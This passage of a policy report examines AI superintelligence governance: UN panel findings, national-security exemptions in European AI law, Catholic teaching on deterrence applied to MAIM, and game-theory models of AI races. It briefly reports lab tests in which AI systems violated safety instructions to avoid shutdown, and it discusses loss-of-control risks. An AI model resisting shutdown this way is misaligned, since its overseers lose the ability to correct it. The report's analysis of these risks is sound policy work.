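The governments' choice makes sense given who builds AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and everyone else shares the remaining 10%. A West African government can do little about how safely a Californian company trains its next model, but it can hope to get data centres and trained engineers through a UN process. A government that ranks capacity first may care about safety nearly as much, but the ranking suggests that for many governments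 the common good in AI is largely about getting a fair share. *Superintelligence Strategy* mostly leaves the question of fair shares until after deterrence has worked.

### The scientific panel

The UN's scientific panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They include two from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Their first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out shortly before the Geneva meeting. A comprehensive report will follow in 2027.

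The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It also finds that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The panel says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because if they wait for solid evidence, they may act too late. It found over 40 types of governance instrument already in use, but their effects are rarely measured. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the panel's work.

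Some of these findings support the security argument. Like *Superintelligence Strategy*, the United Nations panel discusses loss of control and misuse by private actors, including people who might make biological weapons. It does not discuss military uses of AI, autonomous weapons or states' military use of biology and chemistry, because its mandate excludes them. The world's governments' shared scientific assessment of AI therefore omits a bid for military dominance, the danger most likely to set them against each other.

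### What the exemptions cover

Article 3 of the Council of Europe treaty has separate clauses for national security, defence and research. Under the national security clause, a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. A government could still choose to apply it to its intelligence services. The clause adds an understanding that such activities will comply with international law, including human-rights obligations, and will respect democratic institutions. Those obligations already bind the state, so the addition creates no new duty to test or document an AI system, but it does make it harder for a government to cite the treaty as permission to ignore other law.

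The defence clause is simpler. Matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention", and the clause gives the parties no choice and does not mention other obligations.

The treaty also excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion could matter more for superintelligence than the other two. A company could train an extremely capable model, use it in-house for a year to speed up its own research, and argue that it is still under development. Yet the model would already be doing the work that Hendrycks and Khoja consider grounds for sabotage. Parties would still have to exchange relevant information about risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate".

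Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national-security clause a "blanket exemption" and says it applies to any type of entity. A private contractor doing security work could therefore benefit too. An article in SecurityWeek says that when geopolitical tensions are high, a country can define almost anything as relevant to national security. This worry is reasonable because the treaty does not define "national security".

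The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the main law through which the EU will carry out the treaty. Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by public bodies or private companies. A European Commission text on EU Monitor explains that under the EU's founding treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU therefore had little power to regulate intelligence agencies.

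The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a company that sells the same system to hospitals and the army has to meet the Act's requirements for that system, although the army's own use stays exempt. The exclusion also concerns finished AI systems, but the Act has separate duties for companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU, and these still apply when a defence ministry is among the customers.

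The UN excludes military AI rather than national security as a whole. The resolution that created the panel and the Dialogue, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), restricts the activities of both to "the non-military domain". Negotiators tightened this limit over successive drafts. An earlier draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), described only the Compact's commitments as non-military, and in the next UN draft the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI.

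A civilian intelligence agency is not part of the military, so the Dialogue could arguably discuss its surveillance, but none of the four areas of convergence mentions it.

The UN discusses military AI and civilian AI in separate meetings. The General Assembly's resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* "does not cover" civilian AI. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes the first UN gathering on military AI, held in Geneva three weeks before the Dialogue. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, call this division "a clear separation" in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. If a model serves both domains, neither set of meetings can consider all its uses. UN Secretary-General António Guterres crossed the boundary himself when he opened the civilian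 Dialogue with a renewed call for controls on autonomous weapons.

### One camera system, two users

Suppose a company sells a face-recognition system that compares live video from a railway station with a list of wanted people. A city police force in an EU country and that country's domestic intelligence agency both buy the system and connect it to the same cameras.

| Source of rules | City police | Intelligence agency |
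|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime. National law must allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it first. | Does not apply to use exclusively for national security. |
| EU data-protection law | Limits how police may collect and keep the images, and gives a regulator powers to investigate. | Does not apply to national-security work. |
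| Council of Europe AI treaty, once in force | The state must assess risks and provide ways to complain and seek a remedy. | The state may choose not to apply it. |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Any intrusion on privacy needs a basis in law and must be necessary and proportionate. | The same test applies, though courts usually allow more secrecy. |
| National law | Ordinary policing law and courts. | Intelligence law, often with a special commission or parliamentary committee as overseer. |

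The police could not use the live system to look for a shoplifter, and they would normally need a judge's approval to look for a suspected murderer. Some of the more detailed duties for such systems, including logging and human oversight, will apply only from December 2027 because the EU postponed the Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months.

No AI-specific rule binds the agency, even though the effect on a passenger walking through the station is the same. National law may still restrain it strictly, depending on the country.

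The boundary offers some protection against abuse. If the agency lends its system to the police for a football match, the use is no longer exclusively for national security, and the Act applies. But terrorism is both a crime and a threat to national security, so a government could ask the agency to run a search that the police would have needed approval for under the Act.

### Does other law fill the gap?

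Defenders of the exemptions reply that the excluded activities are still subject to general human-rights law and, in wartime, the law of war. This is correct, and human-rights law has practical consequences in Europe. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy because it lacked adequate safeguards such as independent authorization. The intelligence agency in the example could lose a similar case about its cameras.

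Soldiers using AI have obligations too. Bruun and colleagues report that governments agree that the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Governments disagree about what this requires in practice. Austria and Pakistan hold that the law already implies human control and judgement, while the United States regards these as useful guidance rather than a legal requirement.

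While the treaty was still being negotiated, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society group, used the defenders' argument against them. ECNL (2023) pointed out that general human-rights treaties already allow governments to restrict rights for national security, but require each restriction to have a clear legal basis and to be necessary and proportionate. An AI treaty could have done the same, so that intelligence agencies would follow its rules by default and have to justify each departure. This is a strong reply because it shows that governments can protect their security interests without excluding a whole area of activity from a treaty.

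General law also has gaps. The European court has no authority over the United States or China. The law of war applies only in armed conflict, while the spying and covert sabotage in MAIM would mostly happen in peacetime. A more basic problem is that human-rights law mainly deals with harm to identifiable people. Someone whom an agency has secretly tracked can take the state to court, if they ever find out. When a defence ministry trains a model it may be unable to control, everyone is at risk, but nobody has yet suffered an injury they could take to court.

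### How well does separation work?

Keeping military AI separate probably made agreement easier. The General Assembly adopted the terms for the panel and the Dialogue without a vote, which would have been much harder if the new bodies could examine members' weapons. Governments sometimes cite national security even when refusing to sign non-binding texts. Bruun and colleagues note that the United Kingdom gave it as one reason for rejecting the 2025 Paris AI summit declaration.

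But the exemptions may have been broader than was needed to reach agreement. Most of the world's states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the treaties that ECNL cites, even though the covenant has no blanket exemption for national security. The exemptions also haven't brought quick ratification of the Council of Europe treaty, which no individual state had ratified two years after it opened for signature.

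If AI mainly changes work and public services, separate rules for military and intelligence agencies may be tolerable, as they are for many other technologies. But if a state could use superintelligence to dominate others, the national-security exemptions put some of the most dangerous projects outside these frameworks: military models, offensive cyberweapons and secret research.

The two domains already overlap in practice. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release. Tanner and colleagues report that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, is one of the lead agencies. An intelligence agency may therefore have access to a model before the public can use it for everyday tasks.

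Civilian rules can still cover some of these dangers by applying to the model before anyone decides how to use it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, directs developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These risks matter to defence ministries as much as to consumers. By January 2026, most major Western AI companies had accepted the code's safety chapter, according to Bruun and colleagues, but Meta had refused and no Chinese company had signed.

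This works only for models that a company wants to sell. A defence ministry could take a copy of a tested model, retrain it to attack power grids and run it on a classified network, and the AI Act would not apply to the resulting system. The ministry could also train its own model from scratch and never put it on the market.

Separation therefore does little to help deterrence. Chinese officials who want to know whether an American data centre is training a weapon will learn almost nothing from the reports governments make under these frameworks, because the US government can leave out the projects that worry China. American officials have the same problem with China's data centres.

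## Can an ethic of the common good accept deterrence?

Under MAIM, rival states would remain under threat of sabotage until they could agree on something better. Anyone who believes in a common good for all people has to ask whether it is right to support that, even temporarily. The Catholic Church has the most fully developed answer, because it had to decide what to teach about nuclear weapons. Pope John Paul II accepted nuclear deterrence on conditions in 1982, and Pope Francis condemned even possessing the weapons in 2017. Pope Leo XIV adopted the later view in May 2026 in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter with high teaching authority) that deals largely with AI.

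### The conditions of 1982 and 1983

Just war theory is the traditional Christian test of when force is permissible. National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* lists the strict conditions for military defence in the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching. The harm inflicted by the aggressor must be "lasting, grave, and certain", every other means of ending it must have failed, the defence must have serious prospects of success, and the fighting must not cause worse evils than it removes. During the fighting, the rule of discrimination forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and the rule of proportionality forbids harm out of scale with the purpose.

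Nuclear deterrence strained these rules because governments threatened an act that no just war could include, hoping that nobody would ever commit it. Pope John Paul II (1982), in *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly*, nevertheless judged that deterrence based on balance could be acceptable, "certainly not as an end in itself but as a step on the way" to disarmament. Because no world authority could keep the peace, he saw negotiation as the only realistic answer to the threat of war. He also repeated Paul VI's warning that each side in a balance of power wants a small margin of superiority for fear of falling behind, so the search for balance easily becomes an arms race.

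The following year, the American bishops worked out what this meant for their own government. In *The Challenge of Peace*, the USCCB (1983), their national conference, gave nuclear deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" and set three conditions:

- Deterrence may exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. Plans to fight a long nuclear war and win it are unacceptable.
- A state may have enough weapons to deter, but may not seek superiority.
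- Deterrence must be a step towards disarmament, and governments must judge every new weapon or doctrine by whether it makes disarmament more likely.

Applying these conditions, the bishops opposed missiles that were easy to destroy on the ground but could destroy the other side's missiles, because such weapons are mainly useful to whoever shoots first. American officials assured them that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such. But the bishops had learned that the US war plan listed 60 military targets within Moscow, and they concluded that such strikes could kill so many people that good intentions would not excuse them.

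Some of their colleagues found even this too generous. They pointed out that deterrence had not led to much disarmament, and feared that governments would use the bishops' acceptance to justify more weapons. Other Catholics worried about the opposite mistake. Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Catholic Clergy and Laity*, also from 1983, argues that nobody can permanently suppress knowledge of how to build these weapons, and that a state can use them without firing them, by intimidating countries that have none. Both points apply fairly well to AI, since nobody can unlearn the algorithms, and intimidation by a state with superintelligence is much of what MAIM's supporters fear.

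### From acceptance to condemnation

The bishops' acceptance of deterrence depended on progress towards disarmament, so it could lapse. In 1993, the bishops reported disagreement about whether their judgement still held (USCCB, *Excerpts on Building Cooperative Security*). Some people thought it did, because the nuclear powers had made significant cuts and still needed some of the remaining weapons to deter existing threats. Others pointed out that the Soviet threat had gone. Nebel and Giudetti's *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church Regarding Nuclear Deterrence* attributes the Church's later change of mind to a growing sense that confidence in deterrence had become an obstacle to disarmament.

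In his November 2017 *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*, Pope Francis (2017) condemned both the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession". *Pope Condemns Having Nuclear Weapons* (Davenport, 2017) reported that Francis had not firmly condemned possession before. He repeated the judgement in Hiroshima two years later, according to Vatican News (2019). His main reasons were the catastrophe that any use, even an accidental one, would cause and the "mentality of fear" that the weapons serve. He added that the weapons take money from the fight against poverty and give only a false sense of security.

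These reasons apply unevenly to AI. A program that corrupts a rival's training run can't destroy a city if someone releases it by mistake, so the argument from accidents is much weaker for cyberweapons than for warheads. It is stronger for superintelligence, which might do catastrophic harm without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon. A Catholic could therefore condemn building superintelligence more firmly than preparing to sabotage it. The argument from fear applies to both, because MAIM keeps governments safe only while they fear each other.

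### Leo XIV on disarming AI

The Vatican had begun to apply these ideas to AI before Leo became pope. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), issued by two Vatican offices, says that peace means more than a balance of power between adversaries, and that autonomous weapons could set off a destabilizing arms race. It repeats Francis's view that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being. It also says that the fear that AI could threaten human survival deserves serious attention, but that misuse by malicious people is more pressing.

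Leo's language is stronger. When he launched *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) compared AI with nuclear energy, which he said must serve everyone, and called for AI to be "disarmed". *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (Love, 2026) quotes paragraph 110, which defines disarming AI as freeing it from a mentality of armed competition, in which states and companies race for better algorithms and more data to dominate. Leo thinks regulation alone is insufficient. He denies that technical power confers a right to govern and wants AI freed from monopolies and open to debate, but he doesn't ask anyone to give up the technology.

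He is blunter about war. In paragraph 192 he calls just war theory "outdated" and complains that people have too often used it to justify any kind of war, though he keeps the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". In paragraph 194 he says it is a mistake to believe that security requires nuclear deterrence. In paragraphs 204 and 205 he treats Realpolitik, the pursuit of power without regard to ethics, as irresponsible, and denies that peace is a utopian aim.

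In paragraph 218, Leo proposes "healthy realism" as his alternative. Responsible Statecraft explains this as acknowledging that competition, aggression and insecurity exist, and responding with good-faith negotiation, verifiable guarantees and protection for civilians. Francis used the same phrase in 2017 when he welcomed a UN vote against nuclear weapons.

Paragraph 194 leaves a small gap, because a government could agree that deterrence is not indispensable and still keep it for another decade. Francis had closed that gap for nuclear weapons, and Love, a political scientist who advises the Holy See's mission to the UN, sees "no daylight" between him and Leo. She also applies Leo's phrase "relational poverty" to deterrence. The American bishops' *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026) connects the phrase with the use of force and the new arms race, which seems the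 safer reading.

Leo and *Superintelligence Strategy* both oppose letting a single state or company dominate everyone else through AI, but they differ over access. The strategy would keep advanced chips and model weights from rogue states, while Leo wants AI to be "welcoming and accessible". Catholic teaching does allow for nonproliferation. In 1983 the USCCB wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but complained that the superpowers had not kept their promise to reduce their own arsenals. By the same reasoning, a government that denies chips to others owes them some restraint in its own AI projects.

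### MAIM and the three conditions

Leo does not discuss MAIM, and the American bishops wrote four decades before anyone proposed it. Applying their 1983 conditions to MAIM is therefore an inference, not a Church verdict.

The bishops allowed deterrence against the use of a weapon, whereas MAIM is meant to deter its construction. The nuclear equivalent would be a threat to attack any country that started building a bomb. But the bishops also accepted deterrence of other actions that could lead directly to a nuclear exchange, and MAIM's defenders could appeal to this. If an AI that redesigns itself could escape human control within weeks, starting that process would be more like launching a missile than storing one. If superintelligence instead comes through many small steps, as Mazarr expects, the comparison fails and states would be threatening each other over research.

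MAIM does better on sufficiency. It lets each side stop the other, so neither needs to be ahead, which resembles the balance John Paul II had in mind. The strategy's competitiveness pillar fits that balance less well. As Mazarr reads it, the pillar amounts to the margin of superiority that Paul VI warned about.

Cyberweapons are also a problem because a government that has one is tempted to use it early. They often depend on a flaw in the rival's software and stop working once the rival repairs it. The vulnerable first-strike missiles that the bishops opposed create a similar temptation.

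The hardest question is whether MAIM would be a step towards disarmament. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that deterrence will lead to détente, but the bishops wanted immediate, verifiable agreements to halt new weapons, and wanted governments to justify each addition to their arsenals. For AI, this might mean negotiating a verified cap on the largest training runs now, and judging each new sabotage tool by whether it brings the cap closer. A tool might pass this test if it slowed a rival for six months while diplomats talked, but it would fail if it drove the rival to move its data centres underground, where inspectors can't easily count the chips.

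The bishops also suggested that one side begin by taking a limited step for a fixed period and continue only if the other responds, as when President Kennedy suspended nuclear tests in 1963 and a partial test ban followed. The United States could, for example, suspend one kind of automated AI research for ninety days and invite China to do the same. It would risk little and would learn something about China's intentions from a refusal.

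MAIM looks much less threatening to civilians than nuclear deterrence. Sabotage of a remote data centre might kill nobody. It would be harder to defend if the data centre also ran a region's hospitals, and the threats against targets unrelated to AI at the top of MAIM's escalation ladder could bring back much of nuclear deterrence's danger to civilians. In paragraph 198, Leo also forbids entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. Under that rule, a state could not let an AI system decide by itself that a rival had crossed the line and launch an irreversible attack, however little time remained.

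### Is sabotage different from retaliation?

In one respect, MAIM's threat is easier to defend than a nuclear threat. A nuclear power threatens a massacre, so its leaders must either be bluffing or be willing to carry it out. The USCCB held that a government may not intend to kill innocent people even as part of a strategy to prevent nuclear war. Wrecking a rival's computers is a far smaller harm, and a government could sincerely intend it without intending a massacre.

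But nuclear retaliation follows an attack, and if deterrence works it never happens. MAIM's supporters expect states to carry out sabotage if they have to, even against a state that has attacked nobody. Love reports that Leo again rejects "preventive" attacks because they fail the strict conditions of self-defence. Just war theorists generally distinguish prevention, which targets a danger that may develop later, from pre-emption, which targets an enemy who is about to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage self-defence, which is right only if a runaway AI project counts as an imminent attack.

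The Catechism's conditions are difficult to meet. The harm must be certain, but analysts can easily misread a rival's project, as Arnold warned. The defence must be likely to succeed, but sabotage may only delay the project. The alternatives must have failed, and a government that had never offered its rival inspections could not honestly claim that they had.

Proportionality depends mostly on the risk of escalation. Suppose that a state following MAIM has an even chance of carrying out an act of sabotage that would kill ten people, and that one such act in a thousand would lead to a nuclear war that kills 100 million. The expected deaths are five from the sabotage and 50,000 from the war (0.5 × 0.001 × 100,000,000). If the same policy also cuts the risk of human extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, then with eight billion people alive it saves 800,000 lives on average, and the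 sabotage looks justified.

All these figures are invented, and small changes to them reverse the answer. This is a good reason to keep the condition that the harm be certain, because without it a large enough imagined danger could justify almost any attack.

A more permissive standard might apply to the lower steps of the ladder. In the 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that force short of war, such as enforcing a no-fly zone, needs its own rules, somewhat looser than those for war. Covert interference with a training run could plausibly fall under such rules, but a missile strike on a data centre in China or the United States could not.

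### Niebuhr and the defenders of just war

The best-known Christian argument for accepting coercion in politics comes from Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian who gave up pacifism in the 1930s. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), he argued that individuals can sometimes put others' interests before their own, but nations hardly ever can. He thought that goodwill and reason help a little, but that restraining a powerful nation takes power, and that people who renounce power leave the weak at the mercy of anyone who doesn't.

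On this view, Leo asks more of governments than they can give. A follower of Niebuhr might well support MAIM as a balance between two self-interested states, neither of which should control superintelligence alone. But Niebuhr doubted his own country's virtue as well as its enemies'. He wrote in *The Irony of American History* (1952) that a democracy could not engage in an explicit preventive war, though its military leaders might heighten a crisis until war became unavoidable. That warning applies uncomfortably well to MAIM. Niebuhr would probably have asked why anyone should trust American officials to judge, in secret, when a Chinese laboratory had become too dangerous to leave alone.

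Albert (2026), in *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, reaches a similar position from inside the Church. Albert, who teaches intelligence and security studies at Augusta University, agrees with Leo that machines must not make lethal decisions, but doubts that just war theory is outdated. Authoritarian states and armed groups are racing to exploit military AI, and Albert argues that if democracies abstain, they endanger the vulnerable people Leo wants to protect. Albert wants democracies to continue with military AI under much stricter, legally binding limits, but concedes that there is not enough evidence that AI reduces civilian deaths. This is a reasonable case for having military AI, but it gives much less support to attacking someone else's.

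Other critics think Leo has discarded a useful restraint. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian publication, argues that AI's dangers make the just war tradition necessary again. Because a machine has no conscience and can't be court-martialed, the humans who use force must remain accountable for it. The Daily Signal's *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory* (2026) also defends the theory as a restraint on rulers, who are prone to fear and the lust for power. These critics have a point. If leaders abuse a test, the remedy may be to apply it properly, and it is hard to explain what is wrong with preventive sabotage without asking about certainty, last resort and the prospects of success.

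### How far did Leo change the doctrine?

Leo may have changed the just war tradition less than the headlines suggested. Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) presented his remark that just war theory was outdated in the context of the Trump administration's recent use of the theory and his clash with the White House over the war in Iran. Love replies that Leo has not overturned the tradition. Leo mentions peace 67 times and just war once, but he still allows self-defence, which in Love's view covers Ukraine's war against Russia.

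National Catholic Register also sees no radical shift. It cites the Second Vatican Council, which in 1965 accepted a right of defence as long as there was no sufficiently powerful international authority. Cardinal Michael Czerny, a senior Vatican official, takes a harder line there, saying that the right to self-defence remains but that a war is impossible to justify. The American bishops seem to have preferred to avoid the argument, since their 2026 summary for Catholics quotes paragraph 192 but leaves out the sentence about just war.

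Love also regards the 1983 letter as outdated and correctly notes that a letter from one country's bishops ranks well below an encyclical. But speeches rank low too, including John Paul II's message to the UN and Francis's 2017 address. The weightier authorities are *Magnifica Humanitas* and Francis's encyclical *Fratelli Tutti*, which Love reads as condemning nuclear deterrence and possession.

The dispute over just war theory matters less for MAIM than it might seem, because self-defence "in the strictest sense" still needs some test, and the Catechism's conditions are the obvious one. A state that strikes first on uncertain evidence would fail that test, whatever it is called.

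### The Vatican as a mediator

A temporary threat is easier to justify if someone is working to end it. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who has advised the Vatican, argues in the National Catholic Register's *Can Pope Leo Help Stop the 'AI Arms Race'?* that no religion other than Catholicism has the size and central authority to lead a moral discussion of AI. The Holy See also has no AI industry to protect. It could host a summit, offer American and Chinese officials a place to meet, or work quietly through its diplomats.

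But Green thinks China is "absolutely not willing" to listen to the pope, and China and the pope already quarrel over the appointment of bishops. Victor Gaetan, who writes about Vatican diplomacy, sees no evidence that either the United States or China wants to negotiate restraint, and finds it hard to imagine what, short of a disaster, would make them do so. Charles Camosy, a moral theologian, answers that Leo calls for cooperation because it is the best option, even if it is unlikely.

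Leo offered the Vatican as neutral ground for talks between Russia and Ukraine, but later said that it lacked the political leverage to bring them together. A mediator without leverage can still help once both sides want to talk, for instance by carrying offers that neither wants to make in public. It can do little before then, when MAIM would be most dangerous.

### Which common good permits a temporary threat?

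Peters, writing for AI and Faith, called the planetary common good complementary to *Superintelligence Strategy*. Whether that is true depends partly on what the common good consists of.

If the common good consists of conditions that everyone needs, such as safety, freedom and a share in AI's benefits, a threat can serve it by protecting those conditions until governments find a better way to do so. John Paul II and the American bishops reasoned roughly like this about nuclear deterrence. Their view allows governments to begin with deterrence, provided that they negotiate from the start, state what would end the threat, and avoid weapons that make agreement harder. The bishops' 1983 argument could support MAIM only if MAIM included these commitments.

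Others believe that the common good consists partly in the relationship between peoples. Pope Francis holds that peaceful coexistence must rest on solidarity, not on weapons that keep everyone afraid. If he is right, years of mutual threats would damage what they were supposed to protect, so deterrence could not be the first stage of anything Peters would recognize as the common good.

Peters's word "planetary" makes the test harder on either view. An American government might tell its own citizens that a threat is justified because it keeps them safe. But a planetary common good also includes the engineer in Shenzhen whose laboratory is the target, and she could reasonably ask whether the same limit applies to laboratories in California. A threat that binds both sides equally might be justifiable to her, but a strategy meant to keep one side ahead would not be.

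Someone who rejects MAIM on these grounds but still wants protection should find Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium more acceptable, and it seems permissible under Leo's standard of strict self-defence. But Leo's healthy realism also requires verifiable guarantees, so governments would at least have to tell inspectors where any hidden AI facilities are.

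## When is mutual restraint in a state's own interest?

A government that accepts none of these moral arguments could still decide against building superintelligence out of self-interest, if the project would endanger its own country. Most of the conflict between a national-security strategy and the common good would then disappear.

Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean science university KAIST, expects moral appeals to Washington and Beijing to fail. Lee thinks agreement can come only from shared interest, and writes that cooperation "advances when a catastrophic threat becomes a shared interest". Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is already the rational choice for each state. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what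 others choose, can show the conditions under which they would be right.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the game to two mathematicians who worked at RAND in 1950.

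Suppose two states must each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or restrain themselves. If both restrain themselves, each gets a payoff of 3 (the numbers here are this report's own). If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

In a simple model of an AI race between two states, a state gets 5 if it races while its rival restrains itself, 3 if both restrain themselves, 1 if both race, and 0 if it restrains itself while its rival races. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. Promises don't help, because each state gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own. People who think a race is inevitable usually have something like this in mind.

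### Adding a shared danger

Now suppose that racing can cause a catastrophe that would take 20 points from each state, whoever is responsible. If one state races, the chance of catastrophe is 15%, which lowers each state's average payoff by 3 points (0.15 × 20). The racing state now gets 2 on average, and the other gets −3.

What happens when both race depends on how much danger the second racer adds.

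| Chance of catastrophe | Both restrain | Lone racer | Lone restrainer | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 15% with one racer, 18% with two | 3 | 2 | −3 | −2.6 |
| 15% with one racer, 22% with two | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3.4 |

At 18%, each state does best by matching the other's choice. Restraint yields 3 rather than 2 if the other state shows restraint, and racing yields −2.6 rather than −3 if the other state races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Fortune (2026) applies the term "stag hunt" to the United States and China. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag together is stable because neither hunter gains by leaving, but hunting rabbits separately is also stable.

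At 22%, restraint is a state's best choice whatever its rival does. Even if the rival races, joining in would add more danger than advantage.

With these payoffs, racing alone stops being worthwhile once it carries more than a 10% risk. A credible threat of sabotage could have the same effect by lowering the lone racer's payoff. Joining a race that has already begun is worthwhile unless the second racer adds more than five percentage points of risk. A government might therefore join the race even if it believed its rival's project was very dangerous, because it thought its own project would add little to the risk.

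In the assurance game, each state must also judge how likely the other is to show restraint. If the risks are 15% and 18%, restraint is the better choice for a state that sees at least a 29% chance that its rival will do the same. If the risks are only 11% and 14%, it needs to be about 67% sure. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) likewise argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence between governments that don't trust each other.

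### How much goodwill do the states need?

A state that took the planetary common good seriously would also care what happened to its rival's people. Let w be the weight it gives to the rival's payoff, where 0 means no weight and 1 means as much weight as it gives to its own.

If a state gives its rival's payoff a weight of w relative to its own, and there is no risk of catastrophe, mutual restraint is worth 3 + 3w to that state. Racing alone is worth 5 whatever the value of w, because the rival gets nothing. Mutual restraint is therefore stable only if w is greater than 2/3, and few governments have ever valued foreigners that highly.

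If a lone racer creates a 5% risk of catastrophe, each state loses 1 point on average. Racing alone is now worth 4 − w, because the rival gets −1, and mutual restraint is stable once w exceeds 1/4. More generally, if p is the risk from a lone racer, the states need

w > (2 − 20p) / (3 + 20p)

The right side reaches zero at a 10% risk, so two entirely selfish states could keep an agreement. At 15% it is −1/6, so the agreement could survive even if each state took some pleasure in the other's losses.

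The more danger states believe they share, the less goodwill they need to agree to mutual restraint. This should encourage supporters of values-based frameworks, who have had little success in making great powers care about each other. A credible scientific assessment, such as the one the UN panel is preparing, might do more for restraint than an appeal to solidarity. But it has to change what leaders believe, because even a real danger doesn't affect their choice if they dismiss it.

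Self-interest also supports only part of the common good. Two states might end an AI race just to save themselves, but that bargain would not give other countries, such as Ghana or Peru, a share of AI's benefits or a say in the rules.

### When does the danger outweigh the prize?

The first formal model of an AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gave more pessimistic results. In it, several teams can each move faster by skimping on safety. The team with the highest score for capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much each team would hate to see another succeed, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

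If nobody knows how capable any team is, the teams settle on a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ and e are both 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. In the two-team case, halving the enmity removes the risk. Enmity is roughly the opposite of the weight w, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

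In that model, disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a rival it completely detests. In later models, the harm from a disaster can exceed the value of winning the race, which makes restraint easier to justify.

Abraham and colleagues reduce the choice to one inequality. Let A be the payoff from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, B the payoff from coming second, and c the cost to both countries if either of them accelerates. Let x be the chance that a cautious country still comes first when its rival accelerates. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

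(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, if coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, and a cautious country has a 20% chance of beating an accelerating one, the left side is 3. A shared harm above 3 turns the dilemma into an assurance game. However large the harm, racing remains the best reply to racing, because in this model a second racer adds no harm.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the risks of racing to build superintelligence are bound to be high if there is any reason to race at all. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care most about survival. But the same assumptions give rivals a reason to attack the project, as MAIM's supporters expect, and make losing control of the superintelligence extremely dangerous. They also imply that the few people in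 charge of a successful American project would have the same advantage over American courts and voters as the United States would have over China. The paper concludes that rational states would race only if they expected others to.

This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a race because superintelligence would bring total victory, but it is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a large advantage short of domination, because that person still has a reason to hurry and less reason to fear a war or a coup. Katzke and Futerman partly accept this, since they think controls on military AI in general are unlikely to succeed and confine their proposal to superintelligence. States would then need to agree on where ordinary progress ends and a bid for superintelligence begins, which is the problem Abecassis raised about MAIM's red line.

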